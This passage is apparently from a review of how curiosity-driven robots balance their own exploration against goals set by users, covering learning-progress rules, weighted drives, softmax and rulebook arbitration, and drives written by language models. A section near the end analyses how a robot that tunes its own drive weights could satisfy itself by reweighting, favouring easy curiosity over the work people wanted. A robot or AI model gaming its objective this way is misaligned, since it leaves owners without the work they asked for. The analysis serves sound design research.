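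Under an override, the robot puts any outstanding request first and chooses its own goals only when there is none. *Sophia* (2025) describes a persistent software agent that behaves roughly this way. When the user was active, most of its tasks were user commands. During one six-hour period when the user was idle, it completed 13 tasks, all of which it had set itself, such as reading new documentation and reorganising its memory. Because the user was idle, this result is little evidence of how much a half-finished task of the agent's own would delay a new request.

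An override suits chores the robot can already do. If a chore is too hard, the robot fails about 100 times a day and takes ten days to succeed once. If two days of practising its grasp would raise the odds of success to 1 in 20, practising first would save about a week, but a strict override doesn't allow it. Requests within the robot's ability should therefore override its own goals, while requests beyond it need a guaranteed share of practice, some of which should go to the skills they depend on.

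### Goals from a teacher

*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest experiment to a minimum share. It varied the share of episodes in which a teacher, itself a program, picked the goal. A simulated arm had to learn to arrange five blocks in any of about 70,000 reachable configurations, including towers and pyramids. The teacher had a map of all the configurations and kept track of those the arm had found. In a teaching episode, it first proposed a configuration at the edge of what the arm had discovered. If the arm succeeded, the teacher then proposed an undiscovered configuration one block move away.

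Without a teacher, the arm never discovered stacks of four or five blocks. When the teacher chose the goal in 0.1% of episodes, the arm's overall success was more than 30% higher, and at 0.2% it mastered every class of configuration in the tests. Arms that followed the teacher in 5% or 20% of episodes learned faster than an arm that followed it in every episode.

However, the 0.2% figure understates the teacher's influence. The arm stored proposals it had failed at and, as long as any remained, was set to spend half of its free episodes rehearsing them. Up to about half of its practice could therefore go to the teacher's goals. When Akakzia and colleagues removed the rehearsal, the arm with 0.2% teaching struggled, while the one with 20% still succeeded, but more slowly.

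They also tried replacing the teacher with the learning-progress rule, and even sorted the agent's goals into the 11 classes used in the tests. This agent did better than one that chose goals uniformly, but it never mastered the full range, probably because an agent can measure its progress only on goals it already knows about. A person who assigns a goal may be introducing one the agent didn't know existed, which it couldn't discover by ranking the goals it already knows.

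Still, this teacher chose goals to help the arm learn, whereas an owner who asks for clean dishes has no such aim. The experiment therefore shows that a small share of outside goals can be enough for learning, but not what share would satisfy the person who set them.

In *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018), a simulated arm chooses at every episode what result to aim for, how to learn it and whom to learn from, based on which combination has recently brought the most progress. It can explore alone, mimic a teacher's movements, or emulate a teacher by seeking the same result with its own movements. The arm learned to throw a ball to different distances and heights and to place it gently at different angles. It learned more efficiently than arms restricted to one method and came to favour the method and teacher that suited each type of result.

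An earlier version, which learned to place a fishing float on water, imitated its teacher whenever the teacher chose to give a demonstration. Nguyen and Oudeyer argue that it is better for the learner to ask, since help then comes when the learner needs it and the teacher doesn't have to watch for mistakes. That seems right for lessons but is awkward for chores, because a robot that consults people only when it expects to learn from them has no reason to consult them about a job it has mastered.

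### Goals that depend on other goals

A robot can't put a cylinder in a box until it has picked the cylinder up. The plain rule of practising whichever skill shows the most progress works badly when one skill depends on another like this. Placing shows no progress until the robot can grasp, and the rule stops favouring grasping once the robot has mastered it, even though placing still requires it.

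*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning of Multiple Interrelated Tasks* (2019) treats the choice of goals as a reinforcement learning problem of its own. Reaching one goal changes which others are available, so the value of practising a goal includes the progress that later goals may bring, with a discount factor of 0.3 per step. If grasping shows no progress but makes possible a placing goal with progress of 0.20, grasping has a value of 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 instead of zero. A goal two steps before placing has a value of 0.3² × 0.20 = 0.018. The same calculation could pass value from an assigned task back to the skills it needs, which would let the agent practise those skills first, a detour that a strict override forbids.

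Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues (2019), in *Control What You Can*, have the agent learn the chains explicitly. Its top level picks a final task according to

|learning progress| + β × surprise

where surprise is 1 if something moved that the agent's model did not expect to move, and 0 otherwise. The weight β is far below 1, so surprise matters mainly before there is any progress to measure. A second level records how quickly the agent completes each task right after each other task. Leaving surprise aside, the score is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the time taken and T_max the time limit. If the agent can move a heavy box in 400 of the 1,600 steps allowed when it has just fetched a tool, that link scores 0.75. Going straight for the box always fails and scores 0. To plan, the agent starts from the final task and works backward along the strong links: box, tool, own movement. A third level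 picks the exact target for each step, for example the spot where the tool is lying.

The test world contained a tool, a heavy box that only the tool could move, an object that failed to respond to the agent in half of all attempts, and an object that drifted at random. The agent's own movement counted as a fifth task, and the best possible average success across all five was 70%. After about 10 million steps, the agent had learned to control everything it could. Agents using the rival methods, including two driven by curiosity about prediction errors, learned only to move themselves. A version of the agent without the surprise signal did no better, because it rarely picked up the tool by accident and had no other clue that the tool mattered.

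One result shows that random variation can be mistaken for learning progress. Once the agent had learned what it could, it gave most of its attention to the object that worked half the time. Success rates on such an object differ by about 18 percentage points on average between two batches of ten attempts, even when the agent's skill hasn't changed. Goals with 0% or 100% success produce no such noise. This is a mild form of the noisy TV problem. Batches of 100 would cut the difference to about 6 points, but the agent would then need ten times as many attempts to detect a real change.

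Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025), in *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots*, built H-GRAIL for a robot that starts with no goals at all and works in a world whose dependencies change. It makes its decisions in layers:

1. A motivation selector chooses between looking for new goals and improving at known ones.
2. A goal selector picks the known goal with the most recent improvement or, if the robot is looking for new goals, a promising situation to start from, much as Go-Explore does.
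3. A sub-goal selector learns which other goals to achieve first. It experiments more when the robot is doing badly at the main goal.
4. A separate low-level policy for each goal moves the arm.

H-GRAIL, which Romero's team tested on a real robot arm, treats any lasting change in what the robot's camera sees as a possible goal, such as a button lighting up or a cylinder vanishing into the gripper. The robot had six goals to discover: pressing three buttons, grasping a cylinder, and placing it in a square box or a round one. Halfway through the 1,500 rounds of training, the team removed one button and added a new round box. H-GRAIL discovered the placing goals much earlier than either a version that found new goals only by accident or one that searched without choosing where to start. It also adapted better to the change. H-GRAIL's first layer arbitrates between curiosity and a competence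 drive, but both drives belong to the robot, and no person assigned it a goal.

### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

A robot with six goals can track its progress on each one. An agent whose goals are stated in ordinary language may have many thousands, and trying each one even once could use up much of its training. Designers have usually sorted goals into groups and tracked progress on each group, but that requires an expert who knows which goals belong together.

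Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, train a language-model agent to predict its own progress instead. A copy of the model reads the description of a goal and estimates the agent's chance of success, and it learns from the outcomes of recent episodes. The system also stores earlier versions of this predictor. Progress on a goal g is then

|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C is the predicted chance of success. If the current predictor gives "grow a lion" a 40% chance and the earlier one gave it 15%, the progress is 0.25. The agent doesn't need to have tried that exact goal, because success at similar ones changes the prediction for it too.

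The team tested this in a small text world where the agent picks things up, waters plants, and feeds plants to herbivores and herbivores to carnivores. Of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked a necessary object, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. Over 500,000 episodes, the agent reached at least 90% success in every category. No other method without expert groups did so. On goals it had never trained on, its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that kept a separate record for each goal and 0.09 for one that used expert groups.

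The agent with expert groups still learned faster because its random choices reached carnivores more often. It had five groups, one of which held all the impossible goals, so it picked carnivores one time in five when choosing a group at random. MAGELLAN chose among individual goals, so its random choices picked carnivores only one time in 1,000. Gaven and colleagues caution against extending their findings to real-world settings because they used a small model (248 million parameters) in a tightly controlled world.

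Better predictions of progress would help with an assigned task if it resembles something the agent is currently learning, because the agent would expect progress on it at once and take it up without a long trial period. In one test, the team replaced every goal while the agent was learning to grow carnivores, and the agent went straight on to the new carnivore goals. Better predictions wouldn't help with a chore the agent has already mastered, because the agent would correctly expect no further progress and still give the chore the lowest priority.

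Another way to keep skills from dropping out of practice is to combine progress with other measures. *tinyDSM* (2026), a framework for very small robots with little computing power, multiplies novelty, progress and difficulty. The novelty factor is meant to keep any skill from being neglected permanently, but because the factors are multiplied, this works only if the progress factor never reaches exactly zero.

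### Curiosity against competence

H-GRAIL alternates between discovering and improving. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares agents driven by curiosity alone, by competence alone, or by the sum of the two. The curious agents sought novelty or information gain, while the competence drive was empowerment, or control over future states. The agents explored a grid with walls, patches of ice where they slid unpredictably, and lava that ended the episode.

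When rewarded for information gain, a simple agent that tracked its position on the grid discovered the most places, but it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict it and often slid into the lava. When rewarded for empowerment, it never died because it never left its starting place. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it recognised that it had no control there, and had the best ratio of places discovered to deaths.

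The benefit was smaller in Dreamer, which has to learn a representation of the world from images. There, information gain and novelty worked better in predictable worlds, and empowerment worked better in unpredictable ones, where the agent had to keep moving to stay in control. The combinations generally did at least as well as either drive alone. Because Dreamer's representation changed as it learned, familiar places kept looking new, and the agent could satisfy the novelty drive without going anywhere.

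Adding a competence drive thus made curious agents less reckless without a rule about lava. However, it protects only against things that reduce the agent's own control. A kitchen robot that drops a glass has nearly as many options as before, so empowerment would give it little reason to hold on. The agents also trained without an assigned task, so the study doesn't show how strong either drive could be before it interfered with one.

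### How people choose

People appear to use learning progress too. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) gave 102 children a touchscreen game. The children preferred activities that were newer to them and that they were improving at. Those who cared more about progress also tended to learn better.

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) is the study most relevant to assigned goals. In it, 382 adults guessed which of two foods each cartoon monster liked. The monsters belonged to four families. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answers were random, so there was nothing to learn. Everyone made 250 guesses and could switch families at any time. The researchers told a randomly chosen 196 of them to learn as much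 as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could do as they liked.

Assigning people the goal of learning everything helped them master the learnable families, but it also led many to keep working on the random family, which nobody could learn. Of the people given the goal, 88 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of those without it. They also made 36.9% of their guesses on the random family, compared with 23.4% for the others.

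Ten's team then modelled each person's choices using two quantities, recent accuracy and recent improvement. For more than 70% of people, the two together explained the choices better than either one alone. The instruction pushed people toward families they were getting wrong, but did not detectably change the weight they gave to improvement. Among people whose choices depended mainly on improvement, 64% mastered all three families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose families on which their accuracy was low. People were not randomly assigned these strategies, so part of the gap may exist because fast learners had more improvement to follow.

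## How do robots rank curiosity against a user's purposes?

A robot can't work out from its learning progress that its owner wants clean dishes. A robot in a home or factory also has to keep its battery charged, avoid hurting people and do what its user asked. Some roboticists therefore give the robot a weighted list of things that matter, including curiosity. How much the robot explores then depends on who sets the weights and how the robot uses them to choose what to do.

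### Needs and drives

The designer of an open-ended robot doesn't know where it will work, so she can't write down its goals in advance. Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, avoid this problem by defining the robot's purpose in terms of its internal state. A need is an internal state that the robot tries to reach or maintain, such as a full battery. A drive measures how far the robot is from satisfying a need:

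Dⱼ = fⱼ(x − nⱼ)

Here x is the robot's current internal state, nⱼ is the state that satisfies need j, and fⱼ is a function the designer chooses. The robot acts to reduce its drives, and a goal is any situation in its surroundings that reduces one. For example, the goal might be being plugged into a wall socket in one building and standing on a charging mat in another.

The function used to calculate a drive affects how soon a need becomes pressing. If the energy drive equals the missing share of charge, it is 0.1 when the battery is 90% full and 0.7 when it is 30% full. If it equals the square of that share, the values are 0.01 and 0.49, so a nearly full battery hardly affects what the robot does.

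Romero and Bellas's team distinguish two classes of drive. Operational drives concern the robot's survival and the job its designer intends it to do, such as keeping its motors undamaged or assembling parts. Cognitive drives concern learning and include novelty and effectance. Effectance pushes the robot to repeat an unexpected effect until it can predict the effect and produce it at will. The designer writes both classes, and the main difference between them is what they measure.

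The energy drive falls to zero when the battery is full, but the novelty drive never does, because the robot can always look for something newer. Curiosity therefore always competes for control to some degree, and its weight determines how often it directs the robot.

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), a paper on household agents, argues that drives like hunger mostly respond to immediate circumstances and can't settle conflicts between long-term aims such as achievement and pleasure. Its agent instead has seven kinds of value, adapted from a psychological theory of human values, but it still needs a rule for choosing among them.

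### When the most active goal wins

In the 2020 design, the robot remembers which goals have reduced which drives. When a drive rises, the robot activates those goals and any sub-goals that lead to them. The control system removes goals that the robot can't pursue in its current situation, and the robot pursues the most active goal that remains. Curiosity can therefore take control when its weighted drive is the largest, or when the larger drives have no goal that the robot can currently pursue. The 2025 review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* describes a related design in which a separate learner handles each need and the learners compete to choose the action. Results so far suggest that this makes agents more efficient in complex environments.

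Romero and colleagues tested their rule on a Baxter, an industrial robot with two arms. It had to assemble blocks and put the finished pieces in a storage area. Two operators came by at random times. One wanted to inspect the pieces, the other wanted a basket filled with them, and each gave a thumbs-up when satisfied. The robot relied on its cameras, so the experiment used the light level in place of battery charge. Each drive had a value from 0 to 1, which the robot then multiplied by a weight.

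| Drive | Weight | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.0 | Switching on the lamp |
| Effectance | 1.0 | Learning to produce an unexpected effect |
| Satisfying people | 0.95 | A thumbs-up |
| Assembly | 0.85 | A finished piece in storage |
| Novelty | 0.6 | Reaching an unfamiliar state |

The team chose the weights after trying seven combinations, with no operators, each operator alone, and both together. When assembly had a higher weight than people, the robot kept assembling and ignored the operators. When assembly had a higher weight than light, the robot finished only two pieces before the room became too dark for it to work. Romero and colleagues conclude that only the order of the weights matters.

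That is true of drives that are fully on or fully off. But the light drive rises gradually, so the weights also determine when the robot switches. When the assembly drive is fully active, the robot turns to the lamp once the light drive passes 0.85. If the assembly weight were 0.65, the order would be the same, but the robot would switch at 0.65, when the room was brighter.

Late in the run, the robot used up its blocks. Assembly was still its strongest drive, but it couldn't reach any assembly goal, so its novelty drive led it to try skills at random. One was asking for help. An operator saw the empty table and brought more blocks, and the robot went back to work. It also recorded that calling a person could lead to having a block in its gripper, so it could ask directly the next time. A low weight on curiosity worked well here because the robot explored only when it could make no other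 progress.

The weight of 1.0 on effectance is more worrying. It is higher than the weight on satisfying people, so a surprising enough effect would keep the robot busy while an operator waited. The run didn't test this, since the robot had learned its basic skills before the operators arrived.

### Purposes, needs and missions

The designer wrote every drive in the Baxter experiment, but a household robot also has to take on what its user wants, which the designer can't know. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues extend the scheme to cover users' wants in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024, revised 2025). They define a purpose as what designers or users want the robot to learn, do or avoid, stated independently of any particular environment. For example, the purpose "fruit sorted into different containers" means bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples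 in a pot and pears on a plate in another.

The robot has its own internal versions of these purposes. A need is a version that the designer hardwired, and a mission is one that the robot learned from a user. Each has a utility function U, which says how desirable each situation is for that purpose. Utilities can be negative, for things the robot should avoid. To acquire a mission, the robot learns a translation f from its own descriptions of situations to the user's, and then takes over the user's utilities:

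U_robot(m) = U_user(f(m))

If a robot mistranslates a user's purpose, it pursues the wrong mission however well it ranks its purposes. For example, if a user wants ripe fruit on the table and the robot has learned to treat "yellow" as "ripe", it will bring lemons.

In this framework, curiosity is a need because the designer builds it in. Its utility might be the expected reduction in the uncertainty of the robot's models. Safety rules can also be needs, and Baldassarre and colleagues expect designers to rank many of them above missions. A need can also lead the robot to ask its user for missions and their importance. The EU project behind the framework aimed to demonstrate such robots in food and farming, educational entertainment, and industry and retail, according to ISTC-CNR's *PILLAR-Robots*.

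### Three rules for choosing

Each purpose i also has a priority weight, wᵢ. The simplest way to use these weights is a strict hierarchy, in which the robot pursues the highest-priority purpose first and moves to a lower one only when it has satisfied all those above it.

The robot can also choose at random, with better odds for purposes that matter more. The usual formula for this is a softmax, which gives purpose i the probability

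P(i) = exp(β wᵢUᵢ) / [exp(β w₁U₁) + exp(β w₂U₂) + …]

where U is now the utility that the robot could gain from each purpose at the moment. Here β is not a weight on curiosity. It sets how strongly the choice favours the highest score. At β = 0 every purpose is equally likely, and at a very large β the robot nearly always picks the top one, as the Baxter did.

Both of these rules are for purposes that the robot can't pursue at the same time. When one action can serve several purposes, the robot can add them up and choose the action with the highest total:

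U_total = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

In an invented example of how the softmax divides a robot's choices, the robot has a mission, an energy need and a curiosity need, and β is 1.

| Purpose | Priority | Utility | Score | exp(score) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 64% |
| Energy | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 21% |
| Curiosity | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 14% |

Suppose the designer gives the robot ten curiosity needs like this one, perhaps one for each kind of object in the house. The robot then picks a curiosity need in about 63% of its choices and the mission in 28%, although nobody has changed a priority.

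Choosing in two stages keeps curiosity's share at 14%, however many curiosity needs the designer adds. The robot first chooses among mission, energy and curiosity, and if curiosity wins, it picks one of the ten curiosity needs. This works better than lowering the priorities of the curiosity needs or raising β. Even at a priority of zero, each curiosity need contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum, so the ten together still get 38%. Raising β to 3 cuts their share to about 10%, but the energy need then gets only 3%, which could leave the robot with a flat battery.

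The weighted sum has the same weakness. An action that fully satisfied all ten curiosity needs would score 10, while the mission can contribute at most 5.

Designers also have to decide how often the robot makes a new softmax choice. If it chooses every second, it will stay with the mission for just under three seconds on average before switching, which is too short for a task like carrying plates. It should presumably choose again only when it has finished something or its situation changes.

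### What a strict hierarchy loses

Under a strict hierarchy with the mission at the top and curiosity at the bottom, the robot doesn't explore until it has completed the mission, no matter how many curiosity needs it has. This gives owners strong protection against curiosity crowding out the mission.

But some missions, such as keeping a kitchen clean, never end, so a robot that ranks its mission above curiosity might never practise the grasp that would make it better at cleaning. If energy also ranks below the mission, the robot works until its battery is flat. But ranking energy first would make a robot with a 99% charge stop washing dishes to recharge the last 1%.

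A strict hierarchy also ignores how small a difference in mission utility may be. Suppose the robot can carry plates by a familiar route, with a mission utility of 0.90, or by an unfamiliar one, with a mission utility of 0.89 and a curiosity utility of 0.80. Under the hierarchy, the robot takes the familiar route because its mission utility is 0.01 higher. With priorities of 5 for the mission and 1 for curiosity, the weighted sum is 4.50 for the familiar route and 5.25 for the unfamiliar one, so the robot takes the unfamiliar route and learns something on the way, with almost no loss to the mission.

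Weighted sums miss some good compromises, however. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that there are trade-offs they can't reach with any weights. Suppose the robot has three plans for the evening:

- work throughout, with a mission utility of 1 and a curiosity utility of 0
- explore throughout, with utilities of 0 and 1
- do some of each, with utilities of 0.4 and 0.4

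If the weights add up to 1, the mixed plan always scores 0.4 and one of the other two scores at least 0.5, so the robot will never choose the mixed plan, even if its owner would prefer it.

Ranking with a threshold can make a robot split its time between its mission and its curiosity. The owner ranks "mission utility of at least 0.4" first and curiosity second. Working on the mission the whole time and splitting time between the two both meet the threshold, but splitting is better for curiosity, so the robot chooses that. The owner can also rank "battery at least 20% charged" above the mission without sending the robot back to the charger for the last 1%.

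*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes a general way to write such lists. A rule is a function that measures how badly a plan violates it, so the threshold above becomes

r = max(0, 0.4 − U_mission)

which is zero whenever the mission gets its 0.4. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, in which some rules may be tied. If all the rules are tied, the result is a weighted sum, and if every rule has its own rank, it is a strict hierarchy.

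The idea of ranking rules comes from work on self-driving cars and drones. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, one of its developers, argues in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* that a single weight can't put safety first, because a large enough gain elsewhere will always outweigh it. She also argues that absolute constraints give no guidance when a robot can't satisfy them. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the car can only brake too late or swerve toward oncoming traffic, a planner that forbids all harm has no permitted action. With a ranking, the car can still choose the least serious violation.

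Her colleague Konstantin Slutsky points out that different people can fill in different parts of the ranking. A law might put avoiding harm at the top and let carmakers decide whether staying in lane matters more than staying away from the kerb. On a household robot, the designer could fix safety above everything else and let the owner rank missions against curiosity. But if they leave parts of the ranking open, the robot may find several plans and have no rule for choosing between them.

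### A robot by day and by night

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate their framework with an imagined robot that shares a home with a person and a battery charger. The robot's mission is to be near a smiling person during the day, with a priority of 10. Its energy need has a priority of 2. The utility of being at the charger equals the missing share of charge, so a battery at 30% gives a utility of 0.7.

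In two daytime trials, the robot finds the person but neglects its battery. At night the mission has no utility, so the robot recharges, although in one trial it happens to visit the person anyway. The user dislikes both the neglected battery and the night visit, so she lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives night visits a negative utility. The robot now visits during the day, recharges when it has to, and leaves the person alone at night.

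The paper describes the first night in two ways. In the figure caption, the mission's priority is zero, while in the text it stays at 10 and only the utility is neutral. The score is zero either way, so the robot behaves the same, but the difference would matter after the user's correction. If the priority dropped to zero every night, the robot would multiply the negative utility by zero, and nothing would discourage it from waking her. A purpose that forbids something therefore needs a priority above zero for as long as the prohibition should hold.

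The daytime numbers are harder to make sense of. If a visit has a utility of 1, the mission scores 5 even after the user has lowered its priority, while the energy need scores only 2 when the battery is empty. A robot that picked the higher score would still run out of power, and one that used the softmax with β = 1 would choose the charger only about 5% of the time. For the robot to favor charging, a visit has to be worth less than 0.4, or the energy need's priority has to rise when the battery is low.

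That second option fits the framework well. Baldassarre and colleagues want arbitration to change priorities and leave utilities alone. Priorities set how much one purpose counts against another, while utilities rank situations within a single purpose. The user in the story changed the mission's priority because it counted for too much compared with the battery, and she changed the utility of night visits because they were a bad way to carry out the mission.

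Confusing a mission's priority with the utilities within it can damage the mission. Suppose clean dishes have a utility of 1 in the cupboard and 0.6 in the rack. The robot keeps running its battery down to put dishes away, so its owner cuts the cupboard's utility to 0.5. The robot now recharges more often, but it also leaves the dishes in the rack even when its battery is full, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Halving the mission's priority would have made it compete less strongly with recharging while keeping the cupboard better than the rack. Halving both utilities would have had the same effect, because it also keeps the proportions within the mission intact.

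The same distinction applies to curiosity. A lower priority makes the robot explore less, whereas a different utility function changes what it explores.

Priorities can also change automatically, for example with the user, the place, or the robot's recent performance. Using performance needs care because, if a mission's priority rises with the robot's success rate, a mission that is still too hard will lose priority just when the robot needs to practise it. The same thing happens under the learning-progress rule.

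### A robot that sets its own weights

Finding good weights by hand is hard, and the right weights may change with the job. In *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021) let a Baxter robot search for its own weights. The robot had drives for assembling pieces, satisfying a supervisor and keeping the room bright enough, and each started with a weight of 0.5. The experiment ran for 40 trials of 500 time steps each. In each trial, the robot either kept its current weights or tried a new value for every weight. If the new set did better, it replaced the old one.

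The robot only had to assemble pieces in the first 20 trials, but in the other 20 it also had to show them to the supervisor. Romero and colleagues, whose poster on the work covers 30 independent runs, report that the robot adapted the relative strengths of its drives to the change. They also report that whether it worked properly depended more on the order of the weights than on their absolute values. This agrees with the 2020 result, but in both cases most or all of the drives were either satisfied or unsatisfied, and order matters most for drives like that.

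The paper is inconsistent about what the robot was trying to achieve. In the text, the robot minimises the "global drive value", which makes sense because a high drive means an unsatisfied need. But the pseudocode accepts new weights only when that value goes up, so taken literally it would search for the weights that left the robot's needs least satisfied. The value in the pseudocode comes from a step called "EvaluatePerformance", so it was probably a misleadingly named measure of success.

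The pseudocode also keeps the best score so far until a higher one replaces it, even after the job has changed. If a robot scored 10 on an easy job and could score at most 6 on the next, it would never accept new weights. A robot that sets its own weights should therefore periodically retest its current ones.

Such a robot might be able to satisfy itself by changing only the weights. Whether this works depends on how it calculates the global drive value, which the paper doesn't define. Suppose the value is the weighted sum of the drives, and the robot has an assembly drive of 0.8 and a light drive of 0.2, each with a weight of 0.5. The total is 0.5. The robot can lower it to 0.2 without touching a block by moving all the weight to the light drive.

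Adding up the drives without their weights closes that loophole but leaves a subtler one, especially if curiosity is among them. Imagine that the robot compares two sets of weights:

| | Assembly drive | Curiosity drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that favour the job | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Weights that favour exploring | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The robot keeps the weights that favour exploring because curiosity is easier to satisfy than the job. Its needs really are better satisfied overall, but it has stopped doing most of what people wanted.

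Designers can avoid this problem by judging the weights by something the robot can't reweight, such as the number of valid pieces it makes, which Romero's team also tracked. Singh and colleagues made the same separation in 2010 between the designer's measure of success and the reward the agent learns from. The robot can then turn its curiosity up only if that leads to more pieces. But the measure is only as reliable as its sensors. In the 2020 experiment, the drive to satisfy people fell whenever a camera detected a thumbs-up, regardless of what the person was thinking.

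The 2021 experiment can't show how serious this risk is. Its general scheme includes weights for cognitive drives, but the robot had only operational drives, so there was no curiosity weight to increase.

### From a spoken request to a set of weights

Few owners will want to write utility functions. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, use language models to turn a spoken request into weighted missions. The first model talks with the user until the user confirms that it has understood the request. The second breaks the request into missions and gives each a weight, and the third writes a drive for each mission as a line of Python code. The robot still learns for itself how to reduce the drives, because the language models don't control its movements. It also has a built-in need to keep asking until the request is clear.

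The team tested the system on three jobs: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. They wrote 15 vague requests for each, such as "Place the apples where they belong", and used cosine similarity to measure how close the system's final description came to an ideal one. A score of 1 means two texts have the same meaning, and 0 means they are unrelated. The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Talking with the user raised the scores to a high and stable level on all three jobs, while a picture of the desired result helped less on its own. But adding a picture shortened the conversations from an average of 4.5 rounds of questions to 3. Without one, some took as many as 11.

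An expert then checked the drives and found them nearly always valid for sorting cylinders, but invalid in 6 of 15 cases for stacking. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attributed most of the failures to descriptions that were still ambiguous after the conversation. They noticed that a clear description produced essentially the same drives on every run, while an ambiguous one often produced different drives. A robot could therefore generate the drives several times and consult the user again if the results differed.

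For the apples, the system produced these missions:

| Mission | Weight |
|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | 0.2 |
| Red apple on the right side | 0.4 |
| Green apple in hand | 0.6 |
| Green apple on the left side | 0.8 |

The drive for the red apple's position is max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is how far to the right the apple lies. It is 0.4 when the apple is at 0.1 and zero once the apple reaches the middle of the table.

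The weights rise because the language model was instructed to give later steps higher weights. The green apple has twice the red one's weight because it comes later, not because it is twice as important. This works while the missions compete only with one another, but it causes trouble when they compete with curiosity. The red apple at 0.1 has a weighted drive of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A novelty need with a weight of 0.6, as in the 2020 Baxter, would outrank it whenever novelty was more than about a quarter active. The robot might explore instead of starting the job, and concentrate on the job only in its later steps. If a separate list set the order of the steps, the weights could express importance.

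These drives also can't all reach zero together, because that would require the robot to hold both apples at once. After it has put both apples in the right places, the drives for having them in its hand are still active. A robot that explored only after satisfying all its missions would never explore, unless something else signaled that the job was finished.

Finally, the team tested the whole system on a physical robot. The user wanted the robot to put a red cylinder in a box, and to press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently finished in three or four iterations, close to the practical minimum. The team compared it with a robot guided by novelty alone, which searches much less directly. The result is good evidence that drives written by a language model can direct a real robot. The team didn't vary the weight on novelty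 against the weights on the missions, so it is unknown how much curiosity the robot could have had before its work suffered.

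## Can a user's purpose steer what the agent is curious about?

Lowering curiosity's priority makes a robot explore less, but its remaining exploration may be just as useless to its owner. A designer can instead leave curiosity at full strength and limit what it applies to. The kitchen robot would then spend a free afternoon practising with plates and cups and ignore the curtains. In most recent systems, a language model determines which objects and tasks qualify.

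### From a spoken purpose to a reward

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) describes Purpose-Directed Open-Ended Learning (POEL), which is meant for a robot that explores before it knows its tasks. The user states a purpose, meaning a class of tasks, such as tasks with toys. The robot can then expect to work with toys before it knows the specific task, which might be gathering them from the floor or lining them up on a shelf.

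POEL extends LEXA, an earlier agent that learns from camera images and trains two policies. LEXA's explorer seeks situations where an ensemble of predictors disagrees, and its achiever learns to reproduce scenes from the robot's stored images. POEL adds the purpose in five steps:

1. The user says, for example, "Learn to manipulate blue objects", and speech-recognition software turns this into text.
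2. An object detector lists the objects in the scene and their positions.
3. A language model reads the purpose and the list, and returns the objects that matter for the purpose.
4. The robot starts with its arm near one of those objects.
5. As it explores, the robot earns extra reward for staying close to a relevant object and for lifting it.

The explorer's reward has three equally weighted parts:

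r_I = disagreement + near + lifted

"Near" is 1 when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of the object, and "lifted" is 1 when the object is at least 5 centimetres above its starting height. Each is 0 otherwise. A robot that holds the blue cube in the air therefore earns 2 per step, plus whatever disagreement remains.

Disagreement among the predictors shrinks as they learn, but the other two parts of the reward don't, so the explorer might eventually get the most reward by holding the cube still. Having a separate achiever reduces the harm, since the achiever learns to reach goal images and gets no reward for holding anything. It would still do worse if the explorer stopped supplying varied experience.

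Cartoni and colleagues tested POEL on a simulated robot arm surrounded by two boxes and three cubes, one red, one green and one blue. They trained it with one purpose for blue objects and another for green ones, so the red cube was always a distraction. They then gave the robot 24 goals as images: 6 arm postures, 2 cubes to reach, 8 pushes, and 8 tasks of picking up a cube and placing it in a box. They compared POEL with LEXA and with ALAN, a successor to LEXA that also starts near objects and earns reward for changing its surroundings. ALAN's code wasn't available, so the team wrote its own version.

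POEL did much better than LEXA and ALAN on goals that involved the cube named in its purpose. It learned to pick up that cube and place it in a box, even though none of its rewards involved boxes. The other two never began to learn this. POEL did somewhat worse on the cube outside its purpose, and about the same as LEXA on arm postures.

The team trained each condition only three times, and LEXA nine times, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. LEXA and ALAN also received no reward for lifting, which may explain part of the gap. It is fairer to compare POEL's results on the cube in its purpose with its results on the other cube, because the rewards were the same except for the object they applied to. POEL did better on the cube in its purpose, so the choice of object mattered. Baldassarre (2025), in *Open‑Ended Learning Robots*, later reported faster learning and higher success than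 rival methods in two simulated domains.

The loss on other objects is acceptable if the purpose predicts well enough what the user will ask for. Suppose a purpose raises success on relevant tasks from 20% to 60% and lowers it on all others from 20% to 10%. If a share q of the user's requests fit the purpose, the average success rate is 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q). This is above 20% when more than a fifth of the requests fit, so a user who can describe her future requests even roughly would benefit from setting a purpose.

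### Inferring relevance from past rewards

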